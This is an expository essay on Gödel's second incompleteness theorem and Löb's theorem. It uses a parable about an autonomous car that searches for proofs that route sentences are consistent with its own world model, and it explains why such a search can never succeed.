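# Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and agents that search for a proof of their own consistency

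## An agent that accepts only what it can prove consistent

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states roughly that no consistent system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The theorem matters for the design of reasoning programs because a cautious designer might want a program to accept a new assumption only after proving that the assumption does not contradict what the program already accepts. A program with consistent axioms that follows this rule will never accept a new assumption.

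A parable about an autonomous car shows how easily an ordinary-looking algorithm can include this rule. The car must choose between two routes, FAST, which arrives at 1pm, and SLOW, which arrives at 2pm. Its goal is to arrive as early as possible. Its world model covers the road network and the car itself, including an accurate description of the car's decision procedure. In the first version of the parable, that procedure runs as follows.

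1. List the routes (FAST and SLOW) and the possible arrival times (1pm, 2pm and 3pm).
2. Write down every sentence of the form "if the car takes FAST it arrives at time *a*, and if it takes SLOW it arrives at time *b*". With three choices for each time, there are nine such sentences.
3. Shuffle the nine sentences into a random order.
4. Go through them one at a time. For each, look for a proof, no longer than one million characters, that the sentence is consistent with the car's model of the world.
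5. At the first success, stop and drive the route to which that sentence gives the earlier arrival time.

The limit of one million characters guarantees that each search ends. Nothing in the procedure covers the case in which all nine searches fail.

A reader objected to step 4. To prove that a sentence P is consistent with the model, the car must prove that adding P to its existing axioms leads to no contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof for every P, so the car will check every candidate proof up to the limit and find none. If the axioms are inconsistent, the car may find a proof, but its proofs can't be trusted and a wrong turn would be unsurprising. The parable's author accepted the objection and rewrote the step so that the car looks for a proof of P itself, with the model as its starting assumptions. The rewritten car still goes wrong, but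 for a different reason. It runs into what the wiki entry *5-and-10* describes as a difficulty about logical counterfactuals, in which an algorithm that prefers $10 to $5 reasons about its own choice and ends up taking the $5.

The objection to the first version takes only a few sentences to state, and it rests on a good deal of logic.

### Theories, proofs and consistency

The car's axioms, together with the rules of first-order logic, form a theory T. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some". T may have infinitely many axioms, as long as a program can tell whether any given string of symbols is one of them.

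Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, is our example of T throughout. The successor of *x*, written *x*′, is the number after *x*, so 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2. Peano arithmetic has seven basic axioms. By the first three, zero is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, and every number except zero is a successor. Two more govern addition (*x* + 0 = *x*, and *x* + *y*′ = (*x* + *y*)′) and two govern multiplication (*x* × 0 = 0, and *x* × *y*′ = (*x* × *y*) + *x*). Peano arithmetic also includes induction: if 0 has a property, and *x*′ has it whenever *x* does, then every number has it. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that a formula of the language can express, but a program can easily check whether a given formula is one of them.

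A proof in T is a finite list of formulas. Each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic, and the last is the sentence the proof establishes. For example, the second addition axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, and the first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Substituting 0′ for 0′ + 0 in the first of these equations gives 0′ + 0′ = 0′′, which is the theorem that 1 + 1 = 2. A fully formal proof also spells out the substitutions. A written proof is a string of characters, and its length is the number of characters. A program can check the string line by line without understanding numbers.

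Let L be the search bound, the greatest proof length that the agent examines. With an alphabet of 15 symbols and L at one million, an agent searching for a proof has more than 10^1,176,091 strings to try. No physical car could finish that search by brute force. The argument therefore treats the search as an idealisation and grants the car all the time it needs, so the car's failure is not due to a lack of time.

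T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. Any contradiction can be used to state this, and the usual choice is 0 = 1, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, a rule called explosion. If T proves both A and not-A, then for any sentence B it proves "A or B" from A, and since not-A rules out A, it proves B. An inconsistent theory therefore proves 0 = 1. Conversely, any theory that contains Peano arithmetic proves that 0 is not 1, so a proof of 0 = 1 would make it inconsistent.

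An agent can ordinarily use proof as a filter, since only some sentences have proofs. In an inconsistent theory, explosion makes this filter useless because every sentence has a proof. A car with an inconsistent model could prove that FAST arrives at 1pm, that FAST arrives at 3pm, and that there are no roads.

Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. T is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. A sound theory must be consistent, because an inconsistent one would prove 0 = 1, which is false. But a consistent theory can prove false statements. For example, the theory whose only axiom is 1 + 1 = 3 is consistent, because without further axioms the plus sign can stand for a different operation that makes the equation true. Adding the axioms of Peano arithmetic makes the theory inconsistent. Theories that contain all of Peano arithmetic can also be consistent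 and unsound, though the examples are less obvious.

T+P is the theory T with the sentence P added as an axiom. In step 4, "P is consistent with the model" means that T+P is consistent, which is true exactly when T does not prove not-P. If T+P proves 0 = 1, then T proves "if P, then 0 = 1". Since T also proves that 0 is not 1, it proves not-P. Conversely, if T proves not-P, then T+P proves both P and not-P, so it is inconsistent.

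The test in step 4 is weak even without the limits imposed by Gödel's theorem. Suppose the car could consult an infallible oracle for consistency instead of searching for proofs, and that its model has the road times right but leaves open which single route the car will take. In first-order logic, "if the car takes FAST, it arrives at 3pm" is true whenever the car does not take FAST. A sentence therefore passes the test if it gives FAST its correct time of 1pm (the car might take FAST, which makes the clause about SLOW automatically true) or gives SLOW its correct time of 2pm. Five of the nine sentences pass. One of the five puts FAST at 3pm and SLOW at 2pm, and the car takes the slow route if the shuffle places that sentence ahead of the other four, which happens in one shuffle out of five.

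The same reader also objected that a rule letting an agent assume whatever is consistent with its axioms is unsound. Among the five sentences, the one that puts both routes at 1pm is consistent with the model, and so is the one that puts FAST at 3pm and SLOW at 2pm, but they can't both be true of the same journey. The agent would accept whichever it considered first and then have to reject the other. The same problem arises in arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a consistent T leaves some sentence G neither proved nor refuted, so T+G and T+not-G are both consistent. The parable's author replied that step 4 only selects an action and does not add a rule of deduction. That describes the car fairly, but it does not help an agent that does adopt P as an assumption once P has passed. For such an agent, consistency would be a poor test for accepting P even if it could be established.

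### Sentences about proofs

The axioms of Peano arithmetic are only about numbers, but the car's question is about proofs. Gödel connected the two by giving every string of symbols a number. The numbering varies between authors, but the details do not matter much as long as a program can convert strings to numbers and back.

In one simple scheme, each symbol gets a two-digit code, say 11 for 0, 12 for the prime mark, 13 for the equals sign and 14 for "not", and the codes are written side by side. The sentence 0 = 1, which is 0 = 0′ in official notation, becomes 11131112. With one more code for a mark that separates formulas, a whole proof also becomes a single number. A string of *n* characters gets a number of 2*n* digits, so every proof of at most one million characters has a code below 10^2,000,000.

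Operations on strings then become operations on numbers. Putting "not" in front of 0 = 0′ means adding 14 × 10^8 to 11131112, which gives 1411131112. Checking whether one line of a proof follows from two earlier lines is a longer calculation of the same kind. Peano arithmetic has no symbol for powers and no direct way to refer to lists of numbers. Gödel solved this with what is now called the β function, which recovers the item at position *i* of a list as the remainder when a number *a* is divided by 1 + (*i* + 1) × *b*. Suitable values of *a* and *b* exist for any finite list. Addition and multiplication are therefore enough to define powers, lists and everything else that proof-checking requires.

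The result is an arithmetical formula Prf(*x*, *y*), true exactly when *x* is the code of a T-proof of the sentence with code *y*. Since a program can check proofs, for any given number and sentence, T proves either that the number codes a proof of the sentence or that it doesn't, whichever is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this strong representability. Every relation that a program can decide is strongly representable, even in theories much weaker than Peano arithmetic.

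Three further sentences come out of this formula.

- Pr(S) is the sentence "there is a number *x* such that *x* codes a T-proof of S".
- Con(T) is the sentence "no number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1". In the coding above, it denies that any *x* satisfies Prf(*x*, 11131112).
- Con(T+P) is the same sentence for the theory with P added. By the argument given earlier, which T can itself carry out, it is equivalent to "T does not prove not-P", that is, to the negation of Pr(not-P).

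Unlike Prf, Pr(S) cannot always be settled by a calculation. If S has a proof, T can confirm Pr(S) by checking that proof. If S has no proof, no single calculation can confirm this, because the claim covers infinitely many numbers. T can verify that 0 does not code a proof of S, that 1 does not, and so on, but no number of these checks proves the general statement. Con(T) and Con(T+P) are both general statements of this kind.

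The car's limit of one million characters does not change this, because it restricts only the length of the proof that the car looks for. The sentence at the end of that proof, Con(T+P), still rules out contradictions of every length, including those that would take a trillion characters to derive.

### Why the car cannot do without arithmetic

Gödel's theorem does not apply to some simpler theories, and the car's model might be built from one of them. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication, is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. It is also decidable, meaning that a program can determine which. The first-order theory of Euclidean geometry is complete and decidable too. A car that only added up travel times and compared the totals could use Presburger arithmetic, and the incompleteness theorems would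 not apply to its model.

This car's model also includes the car itself, whose behaviour depends on whether certain proofs exist. The model therefore needs sentences about strings, about rules applied to strings, and about the existence of a string that passes a check. A theory that can handle these things in general already contains a fair amount of arithmetic, even if it doesn't mention numbers by name. The theorem applies to any theory in which one can define the concepts of a suitable arithmetic and prove the translations of its theorems, which is why it covers set theory. The standard proofs need roughly what logicians call primitive recursive arithmetic, which is weaker than Peano arithmetic but suffices for reasoning about formulas and proofs. It is therefore more than enough for T to contain Peano arithmetic, and the argument doesn't use the axioms about roads.

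Let T be a theory that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise, and let P be any sentence in the language of T. The agent examines every string of at most L characters, looking for a T-proof of Con(T+P).

If T is consistent, the search fails for every P and every L. It fails whether P is the correct sentence about the two routes, one of the false ones, or even 0 = 0.

If T is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including Con(T+P) for every P. Con(T+P) is then false, because T+P is inconsistent too. Whether the agent finds a proof of Con(T+P) depends only on whether the shortest one fits within L characters. Finding one would give the agent no reason to accept P, since T also proves the negation of Con(T+P).

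## Gödel's second theorem, step by step

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem has three hypotheses about a theory T and the sentence Con(T), which expresses that T is consistent. First, a program can list the axioms of T. Second, T contains enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about proofs; Peano arithmetic is more than enough. Third, Con(T) is built from a standard formula for provability, where "standard" is defined by the three conditions below. Under these hypotheses, if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

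The car's proof checker has to recognise axioms, but a program that can list them is enough, because the listed axioms can be replaced by recognisable ones with the same consequences. Suppose a program lists the axioms as A₁, A₂, A₃, .... Replace each Aₙ with *n* copies of itself joined by "and". A program can recognise the new axioms by counting the copies and running the list that far. If no program can list the axioms, the theorem can fail. Cheng (2020), in *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, cites an example by Karl-Georg Niebergall, an extension of Peano arithmetic that proves its own consistency sentence.

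### Three conditions on provability

Gödel announced the result in an abstract in October 1930, but his 1931 paper only sketches the proof. He promised the details in a sequel that never appeared. The first full proof came in 1939, in the second volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik* by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, with Bernays as the main author. They found conditions on the provability formula that suffice for the theorem. In 1955 Martin Löb gave the tidier set that logicians now use. Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, credits D1 and D2 below to Hilbert and Bernays and D3 to Löb.

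Write A → B for "if A, then B", A ↔ B for "A if and only if B", and T ⊢ S for "T proves S". The derivability conditions are:

- **D1.** If T proves S, then T proves that S is provable. In symbols: if T ⊢ S, then T ⊢ Pr(S).
- **D2.** T proves that provability respects modus ponens, the rule that leads from A → B and A to B. In symbols: T ⊢ Pr(A → B) → (Pr(A) → Pr(B)).
- **D3.** T proves that if S is provable, then it is provable that S is provable. In symbols: T ⊢ Pr(S) → Pr(Pr(S)).

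D1 holds because T can confirm Pr(S) by checking an actual proof of S.

D2 lets T derive the provability of B from the provability of A → B and of A, without being given specific proofs. Writing a proof of A → B and a proof of A one after the other, then adding B as the last line, produces a proof of B. T has to prove this for all codes at once, which requires some elementary facts about lists.

D3 is D1 carried out inside T. D1 applies only when there is an actual proof, but an argument inside T that begins "suppose T proves G" merely supposes one. D3 lets T infer from that supposition that T proves "T proves G".

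D3 also takes the most work to prove. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, the proof for Peano arithmetic takes about a dozen tedious pages. The usual strategy is to prove the more general result that T ⊢ A → Pr(A) for every sentence A that contains no unlimited "for every number". If such a sentence is true, a finite search can confirm it, and this argument can be formalised in T. D3 is a special case because Pr(S) has the form "there is a number that passes this check". *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), which verifies the theorems by computer, takes the same approach because D3 alone is not general enough to prove by induction.

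Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, avoids most of this work by changing the provability formula. He adds a rule that lets a proof go from a line A to the line Pr(A). By D1, this rule yields no new theorems. D3 then becomes as easy to prove as D2, by appending the line Pr(S) to the proof of S. However, the resulting proof covers only consistency statements of Oberhoff's form, and a proof for the textbook formula still takes the dozen pages.

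The three conditions don't define provability. Oberhoff points out that the formula *x* = *x* satisfies all of them. Used as a provability formula, it makes every sentence "provable", so the matching consistency statement is false and a consistent T trivially fails to prove it. A provability formula must also be correct, meaning that Pr(S) is true exactly when T proves S. The formula built from Prf has this property.

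### The sentence G

The proof needs a sentence that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability. The diagonal lemma supplies one, since for any formula A(*x*) about a number *x*, it gives a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(the code of D).

To construct D, start with any formula F(*x*) and let *f* be its code. Putting the numeral for *f* in place of *x* gives a sentence F(*f*), which has its own code, *d*(*f*). A program can calculate *d*(*f*) from *f*, and T has a formula for this calculation, as it does for any calculation that a program can perform.

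Now let F(*x*) be the formula A(*d*(*x*)), let *f* be the code of this formula, and let D be F(*f*). Then D is the sentence A(*d*(*f*)). By definition, *d*(*f*) is the code of F(*f*), and therefore the code of D. T proves this equality, so it also proves D ↔ A(the code of D). This isn't circular, because D contains instructions for calculating a number, and that number is the code of D.

If A(*x*) is "no number codes a T-proof of the sentence with code *x*", the lemma gives Gödel's sentence G, with T ⊢ G ↔ not-Pr(G). The lemma establishes only that the two sides have the same truth value, which is all the proof needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore cautions against taking literally the popular description of G as a sentence that says of itself that it is unprovable.

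A consistent T does not prove G. If T proved G, then by D1 it would also prove Pr(G). Since T proves G ↔ not-Pr(G), it would prove not-Pr(G) too, and would be inconsistent. G is therefore true if T is consistent, because G is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove G.

D1 can't be strengthened to T ⊢ S → Pr(S) for every S, because G is a counterexample when T is sound. T proves G → not-Pr(G), so if it also proved G → Pr(G), it would prove not-G. But not-G is equivalent to Pr(G), which is false when T is consistent, and a sound T proves no false sentences.

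### The argument inside T

The proof that a consistent T does not prove G used only facts about finite strings, and T can prove these facts. Gödel's idea was to carry out the same proof in T. Each of the following lines is a theorem of T.

1. G ↔ not-Pr(G) (diagonal lemma)
2. G → (Pr(G) → 0 = 1) (from 1 by logic)
3. Pr(G → (Pr(G) → 0 = 1)) (D1 applied to 2)
4. Pr(G) → Pr(Pr(G) → 0 = 1) (from 3 by D2)
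5. Pr(G) → (Pr(Pr(G)) → Pr(0 = 1)) (from 4 by D2)
6. Pr(G) → Pr(Pr(G)) (D3)
7. Pr(G) → Pr(0 = 1) (from 5 and 6)
8. Con(T) → not-Pr(G) (from 7, since Con(T) is not-Pr(0 = 1))
9. Con(T) → G (from 8 and 1)

Line 7 formalizes the earlier argument that if T has a proof of G, it also has a proof of 0 = 1. None of the nine lines depends on whether T is consistent.

Now suppose that T proves Con(T). Three more theorems follow.

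10. G (from 9 and the supposition)
11. Pr(G) (D1 applied to 10)
12. not-Pr(G) (from 1 and 10)

Lines 11 and 12 contradict each other. So if T proves Con(T), T is inconsistent, and a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

T also proves the converse of line 9. Since 0 = 1 implies G by explosion, D1 and D2 give Pr(0 = 1) → Pr(G), so not-Pr(G) implies Con(T). T therefore proves that G, the artificial-looking sentence from the diagonal lemma, is equivalent to Con(T).

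### Löb's theorem

The diagonal lemma also yields a sentence H that T proves equivalent to its own provability, rather than its unprovability, so T ⊢ H ↔ Pr(H). In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves H. The answer isn't obvious, because H could apparently be true and provable or false and unprovable. In 1955 Löb showed that T does prove H, as a consequence of a much more general theorem that if T proves Pr(S) → S, then T proves S.

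The proof resembles a paradox named after the logician Haskell Curry. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that C is true. Then, by what C states, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if C is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what C states, so C is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

The paradox does not arise in T, because T has no formula that defines truth for its own sentences. Löb replaced truth with provability. The step from "C is provable" to S then requires the assumption Pr(S) → S. Let C now be a sentence that T proves equivalent to Pr(C) → S. Again, every line is a theorem of T.

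1. C ↔ (Pr(C) → S) (diagonal lemma)
2. Pr(C → (Pr(C) → S)) (D1 applied to half of 1)
3. Pr(C) → (Pr(Pr(C)) → Pr(S)) (from 2 by D2, used twice)
4. Pr(C) → Pr(Pr(C)) (D3)
5. Pr(C) → Pr(S) (from 3 and 4)
6. Pr(S) → S (the assumption)
7. Pr(C) → S (from 5 and 6)
8. C (from 1 and 7)
9. Pr(C) (D1 applied to 8)
10. S (from 7 and 9)

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which S is 0 = 1. If T proves Con(T), which is not-Pr(0 = 1), then by logic it proves Pr(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

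Löb's theorem also applies to other choices of S. A consistent T proves "if T proves S, then S" only when it already proves S. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Unless Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, it does not prove "if Peano arithmetic proves the twin prime conjecture, then the conjecture is true". A consistent T therefore can't prove every sentence of the form "if T proves S, then S", a collection called the soundness schema for T. This means an agent that reasons in T can't use T to justify a general policy of trusting proofs in T.

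### The theorem as a theorem of T

T can also prove the second incompleteness theorem about itself. The proof about G established Con(T) → G as line 9. D1 and D2 turn this into Pr(Con(T)) → Pr(G). Line 8 was Con(T) → not-Pr(G). Put together, these give

T ⊢ Con(T) → not-Pr(Con(T)).

If T is consistent, in other words, then T does not prove that it is consistent, and T proves this conditional.

The formalised version of Löb's theorem is T ⊢ Pr(Pr(S) → S) → Pr(S). Provability logic, the study of the general laws that Pr obeys, takes this as an axiom, as nLab's *Löb's theorem* explains. The proof applies Löb's theorem to the formalised statement, here called F. The argument within T starts from the assumptions Pr(F) and Pr(Pr(S) → S). D3 gives Pr(Pr(Pr(S) → S)), and with Pr(F) and D2 this yields Pr(Pr(S)). Applying D2 again, with the assumption Pr(Pr(S) → S), yields Pr(S). T therefore proves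 Pr(F) → F, so by Löb's theorem it proves F. When S is 0 = 1, F becomes Pr(Con(T)) → Pr(0 = 1), which is the contrapositive of the formalised second theorem.

### Consistent theories that prove their own inconsistency

A theory T+P is consistent exactly when T does not prove not-P. Let P be not-Con(T). By the second theorem, a consistent T does not prove Con(T), so the theory U = T+not-Con(T) is consistent.

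U proves that T is inconsistent, because that is one of its axioms. Every T-proof is also a U-proof, and U proves this, so U proves not-Con(U) too, even though U is consistent. Cheng describes such a theory as consistent from the external perspective and inconsistent from its own. U is an example of a consistent but unsound theory that contains Peano arithmetic.

The explanation depends on what the axioms allow a "number" to be. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold, and every consistent first-order theory has one. So U has a model, and some element *c* of that model satisfies "*c* codes a T-proof of 0 = 1".

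The element *c* must be a nonstandard number, one that comes after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, .... Since T is consistent, no ordinary number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1, and T can prove this for each ordinary number by calculation. U contains T, so these results also hold in the model, and *c* can't be an ordinary number. *c* has a predecessor *c* − 1, which has a predecessor *c* − 2, and so on, but counting down from *c* never reaches an ordinary number.

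With two digits per symbol, every finite string has an ordinary number as its code. Since *c* is not an ordinary number, the "proof" it codes is longer than any finite string. In the model, *c* satisfies the formula for proof-checking, but no one could write the proof down and no program could output it, so it is not a proof in the sense relevant to the car.

Better axioms would not remove the nonstandard numbers. Any first-order theory of the natural numbers stays consistent when we add a new constant *c* with the axioms *c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2 and so on, because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, and some large ordinary number satisfies all of those. The enlarged theory therefore has a model, in which *c* is nonstandard. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, uses such models to separate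 two similar-looking claims. The sentences "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1" and so on concern only ordinary numbers, and T proves each of them. Con(T) is a single sentence about every element of every model of T, and it is false in some of those models.

U shows why reading Pr(S) as S is a mistake. U proves that it has a proof of 0 = 1, but no such proof exists. An agent with unsound axioms can therefore prove that a proof exists and search forever without finding it.

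By the second theorem, a consistent T does not prove Con(T), but it might still prove not-Con(T), just as U proves not-Con(U). Cheng notes that 1-consistency, a stronger assumption than consistency, rules this out. Roughly, T is 1-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number that passes this check". Every sound theory is 1-consistent.

### Weaker hypotheses

In 1973 Jeroslow proved the theorem without D2, the condition on modus ponens, by strengthening the condition that provable sentences are provably provable. (Some texts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, list the modus ponens condition third, so they say he dropped D3.) One version of the result, which Kurahashi proves in a few lines, keeps D1 and requires T ⊢ A → Pr(A) for every A of the form "there is a number that passes a given check".

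The proof uses a different self-referential sentence. Let J be a sentence of that form with T ⊢ J ↔ Pr(not-J), so that J is equivalent to its own refutability. A consistent T cannot prove not-J, because by D1 it would then also prove Pr(not-J), and hence J. But T proves J → Pr(not-J) and, by the strengthened condition, J → Pr(J), so it proves that if J is true, then both J and not-J are provable. If T could also prove that no sentence is both provable and refutable, it would prove not-J, which a consistent T cannot do. The argument uses this consistency statement only for J, and *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) states the result in this sharper form.

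Jeroslow's theorem is about the statement "no sentence is both provable and refutable", while Con(T) is the statement "0 = 1 is not provable". The two are equivalent for a standard provability formula, but without D2 they may not be. Kurahashi constructs formulas that meet Jeroslow's conditions even though T proves the corresponding version of "0 = 1 is not provable". Löb's theorem still needs all three of the usual conditions.

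The theorem also holds when T contains much less arithmetic. According to Grobner, the three derivability conditions already hold when T allows induction only for formulas of the form "there is a number that passes this check", and with the usual codings they hold in a still weaker system called elementary arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, which has the seven basic axioms and no induction, is too weak for the standard proof. It can't prove that addition is associative, and D3 may fail for it. Cheng reports that Pavel Pudlák nevertheless extended the theorem by a different method, showing that no consistent theory with listable axioms proves its own consistency if it can interpret Robinson arithmetic. Whether such weak theories can really express consistency is disputed.

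### Doubt, trust and weaker theories

The theorem gives no reason to doubt T, because among the theories it covers, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency. The theorem concerns only what follows from T's axioms, so people can still have conclusive arguments for T's consistency that use other principles.

Other theories can prove Con(T) too. The simplest is T+Con(T), which proves it in one line. *The Unprovability of Consistency* remarks that proving the standard axioms of set theory consistent in a stronger theory would hardly reassure sceptics. The same goes for T, since T+Con(T) contains every axiom of T and is therefore inconsistent if T is.

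Hilbert wanted to prove the consistency of strong mathematical theories in a much weaker theory, one that deals with proofs only as finite strings and that nobody would seriously doubt. The second theorem rules this out whenever the strong theory contains the weak one. The strong theory proves everything the weak one does, so a consistency proof in the weak theory would give the strong theory a proof of its own consistency, which it can't have. For the same reason, a small, well-trusted part of the car's axioms can't prove that the full set is consistent.

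## Why no proposition at all can be proved consistent with the axioms

Gödel's second theorem rules out a T-proof of Con(T). In step 4 the car looks for a T-proof of a different sentence, Con(T+P), about the larger theory it would have after accepting P. A short argument extends the theorem to this sentence, whatever P is.

### From the larger theory to the smaller

Every axiom of T is also an axiom of T+P, so every proof in T is also a proof in T+P. In particular, a proof of 0 = 1 in T would also be a proof of 0 = 1 in T+P. So if T+P is consistent, T is consistent.

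T can also prove this. In T, Con(T+P) is equivalent to not-Pr(not-P). The argument then takes four lines, each a theorem of T.

1. 0 = 1 → not-P (explosion, since T proves that 0 is not 1)
2. Pr(0 = 1 → not-P) (D1 applied to 1)
3. Pr(0 = 1) → Pr(not-P) (from 2 by D2)
4. Con(T+P) → Con(T) (from 3, by reversing the conditional)

Suppose that T proves Con(T+P). By line 4, T also proves Con(T), so T is inconsistent by the second theorem. Therefore, a consistent T cannot prove Con(T+P).

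The derivation uses no property of P, so P could be about roads, prime numbers or the car's own program. Choosing P more carefully can't help, because any proof that T+P is consistent also proves that T is consistent.

T can't even prove that some sentence or other is consistent with it. If T were inconsistent, it would refute every sentence, so no sentence would be consistent with it. T can prove this conditional, so it can also prove that if some sentence is consistent with T, then Con(T) holds.

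### No proof that anything is unprovable

Con(T+P) is the statement that T does not prove not-P. A consistent T proves no statement of the form "T does not prove X". Boolos (1994) states this result for mathematics as a whole in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*: unless mathematics is "a lot of bunk", "no claim of the form 'claim X can't be proved' can be proved".

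Löb's theorem gives a quick derivation. Suppose that T proves not-Pr(S) for some sentence S. A conditional with a false first half is true, so T also proves Pr(S) → S. By Löb's theorem, T then proves S, and by D1 it proves Pr(S), which contradicts not-Pr(S). So T is inconsistent. In the car's case, S is not-P.

This route yields something that the first one did not. On the way to the contradiction it produces a proof of S, which in the car's case is a proof of not-P. Anyone who had a T-proof that P is consistent with T could convert it into a T-proof that P is false. The formal version is an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the textbook that contains the chapter on the unprovability of consistency. For the car it reads

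T ⊢ Pr(Con(T+P)) → Pr(not-P).

So before the car examines any candidate, it can prove that step 4 can succeed only for a sentence that its own model refutes.

Another exercise in the same book concerns the counterpart of D3 for unprovable sentences, not-Pr(S) → Pr(not-Pr(S)), meaning that if S is unprovable, then it is provable that S is unprovable. A theory that proved every instance of this counterpart would prove its own inconsistency, though a designer might well assume that a reasoner with full knowledge of its own rules satisfies both D3 and the counterpart. T proves Pr(not-Pr(S)) → Pr(S), and together with the counterpart this gives not-Pr(S) → Pr(S), which is equivalent to Pr(S). Since S was arbitrary, we can take it to be 0 = 1, and Pr(0 = 1) means that T is inconsistent.

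Accepting P provisionally and then using P to check it fails too, because the second theorem also applies to the enlarged theory T+P. If T+P is consistent, it doesn't prove Con(T+P). Applying the second theorem to an enlarged theory also gives a proof of Löb's theorem, which *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* sets out. Suppose that T proves Pr(X) → X. Then T proves not-X → not-Pr(X), so T+not-X proves not-Pr(X). But "T does not prove X" is equivalent to "T+not-X is consistent", so T+not-X proves its own consistency. By the second theorem, T+not-X is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves X.

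### Three propositions that fail alike

Let T consist of Peano arithmetic and some correct facts about the roads, and assume that T is sound.

We first let P be 0 = 0. T already proves P, so T+P has exactly the same theorems as T. Con(T+P) is then equivalent to Con(T), so the search for a proof of Con(T+P) fails.

Next, let P be a road fact that is already an axiom, say that FAST is shorter than SLOW. T+P is then the same theory as T, and step 4 requires a proof that the model is consistent with one of its own axioms. T has a one-line proof of P, but this doesn't rule out a proof of not-P, because an inconsistent theory proves both. To rule out a proof of not-P, the car would need to prove Con(T).

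Finally, let P be Gödel's sentence G, which T neither proves nor refutes if T is sound. Then T+G and T+not-G are both consistent, but T cannot prove that either one is.

The search also fails when P is 0 = 1, since Con(T+P) is then false and a sound T proves no falsehoods. The search fails whether P is an arithmetical triviality, a fact on the map, an undecided sentence or a contradiction, so the car learns nothing about P from a failed search.

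### Rejecting without ever admitting

The car could run a second search, for a T-proof of not-P. If P is "FAST is longer than SLOW", such a proof follows from the map and a little arithmetic, and a long enough search will find it. The car then knows that T+P is inconsistent. By D1 it can also prove this, because Pr(not-P) is the negation of Con(T+P).

If T is consistent, it can prove the inconsistency of every sentence inconsistent with it, but it cannot prove that any sentence is consistent with it. The agent can therefore reject propositions by this test but never admit one. A long search that finds no refutation of P does not prove Con(T+P), since a refutation may be longer than any given length.

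An agent should reject P only if it has a proof of not-P. A proof of not-Con(T+P) is weaker evidence. For example, the theory U = T+not-Con(T) is consistent if T is, yet it proves not-Con(U). The contrapositive of line 4 of the first derivation, applied to U, is not-Con(U) → not-Con(U+P). U therefore proves, for every P, that adding P to U produces a contradiction. An agent with these axioms that accepted such proofs as grounds for rejection would reject even 0 = 0, although U does not prove its negation.

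### What no program can list

Computability theory has a similar-sounding result, that no program can list exactly the sentences consistent with T. Neither this result nor the one about the car implies the other in any simple way.

A program can list the sentences inconsistent with T by generating all T-proofs in turn and printing P whenever a proof ends in not-P. If another program could list all the sentences consistent with T, the two could run side by side, and any given sentence would eventually appear on one list. That would make T decidable, because T proves S exactly when not-S is inconsistent with T.

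A consistent T that contains Peano arithmetic is undecidable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof. If a program could decide which sentences T proves, there would be a formula B(*x*) such that T proves B(the code of S) when T proves S, and proves not-B(the code of S) when it doesn't. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D that T proves equivalent to not-B(the code of D). If T proved D, it would prove both B(the code of D) and its negation, so a consistent T does not prove D. But then T proves not-B(the code of D), and therefore proves D, which is a contradiction. So there is no such program.

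A program can still list some of the sentences that are consistent with T. If T is consistent, a program that prints 0 = 0, 0′ = 0′, 0′′ = 0′′ and so on lists only such sentences. The result about the car is much more restrictive, because T can't prove that even the first sentence on that list is consistent with T.

This result is also narrower than the computability result, since it restricts only proofs in T. The theory T+Con(T) easily proves that 0 = 0 is consistent with T. *On the Constructive Truth and Falsity in Peano Arithmetic* (2019) studies arithmetical sentences whose unprovability in Peano arithmetic can be proved once a suitable consistency statement is added to the axioms. The computability result limits these stronger theories too. A program can list the theorems of such a theory, so if the theory proves no false statements about consistency with T, there must be some sentences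 consistent with T whose consistency it cannot prove.

A consistency test may miss the sentences an agent most wants. Suppose an agent reasons in T+Con(T), where T is sound, and accepts a candidate sentence only if it can prove the sentence consistent with T. The formalised second theorem, Con(T) → not-Pr(Con(T)), lets the agent prove that not-Con(T) is consistent with T, so this false sentence passes. Con(T) is true and is one of the agent's axioms, but it does not pass, because the agent would have to prove that T+Con(T) is consistent, and it cannot prove its own consistency.

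### If an oracle answered the question

Suppose the agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. The agent could then find out whether any proposition P is consistent with T without needing a proof of consistency. It would submit a program that goes through all T-proofs and stops if it reaches a proof of not-P. P is consistent with T exactly when that program runs forever.

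The reader also objects to *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car*, the parable about the two routes, because a rule that adopts whatever is consistent with T can adopt both a sentence and its negation. The oracle does not resolve this objection.

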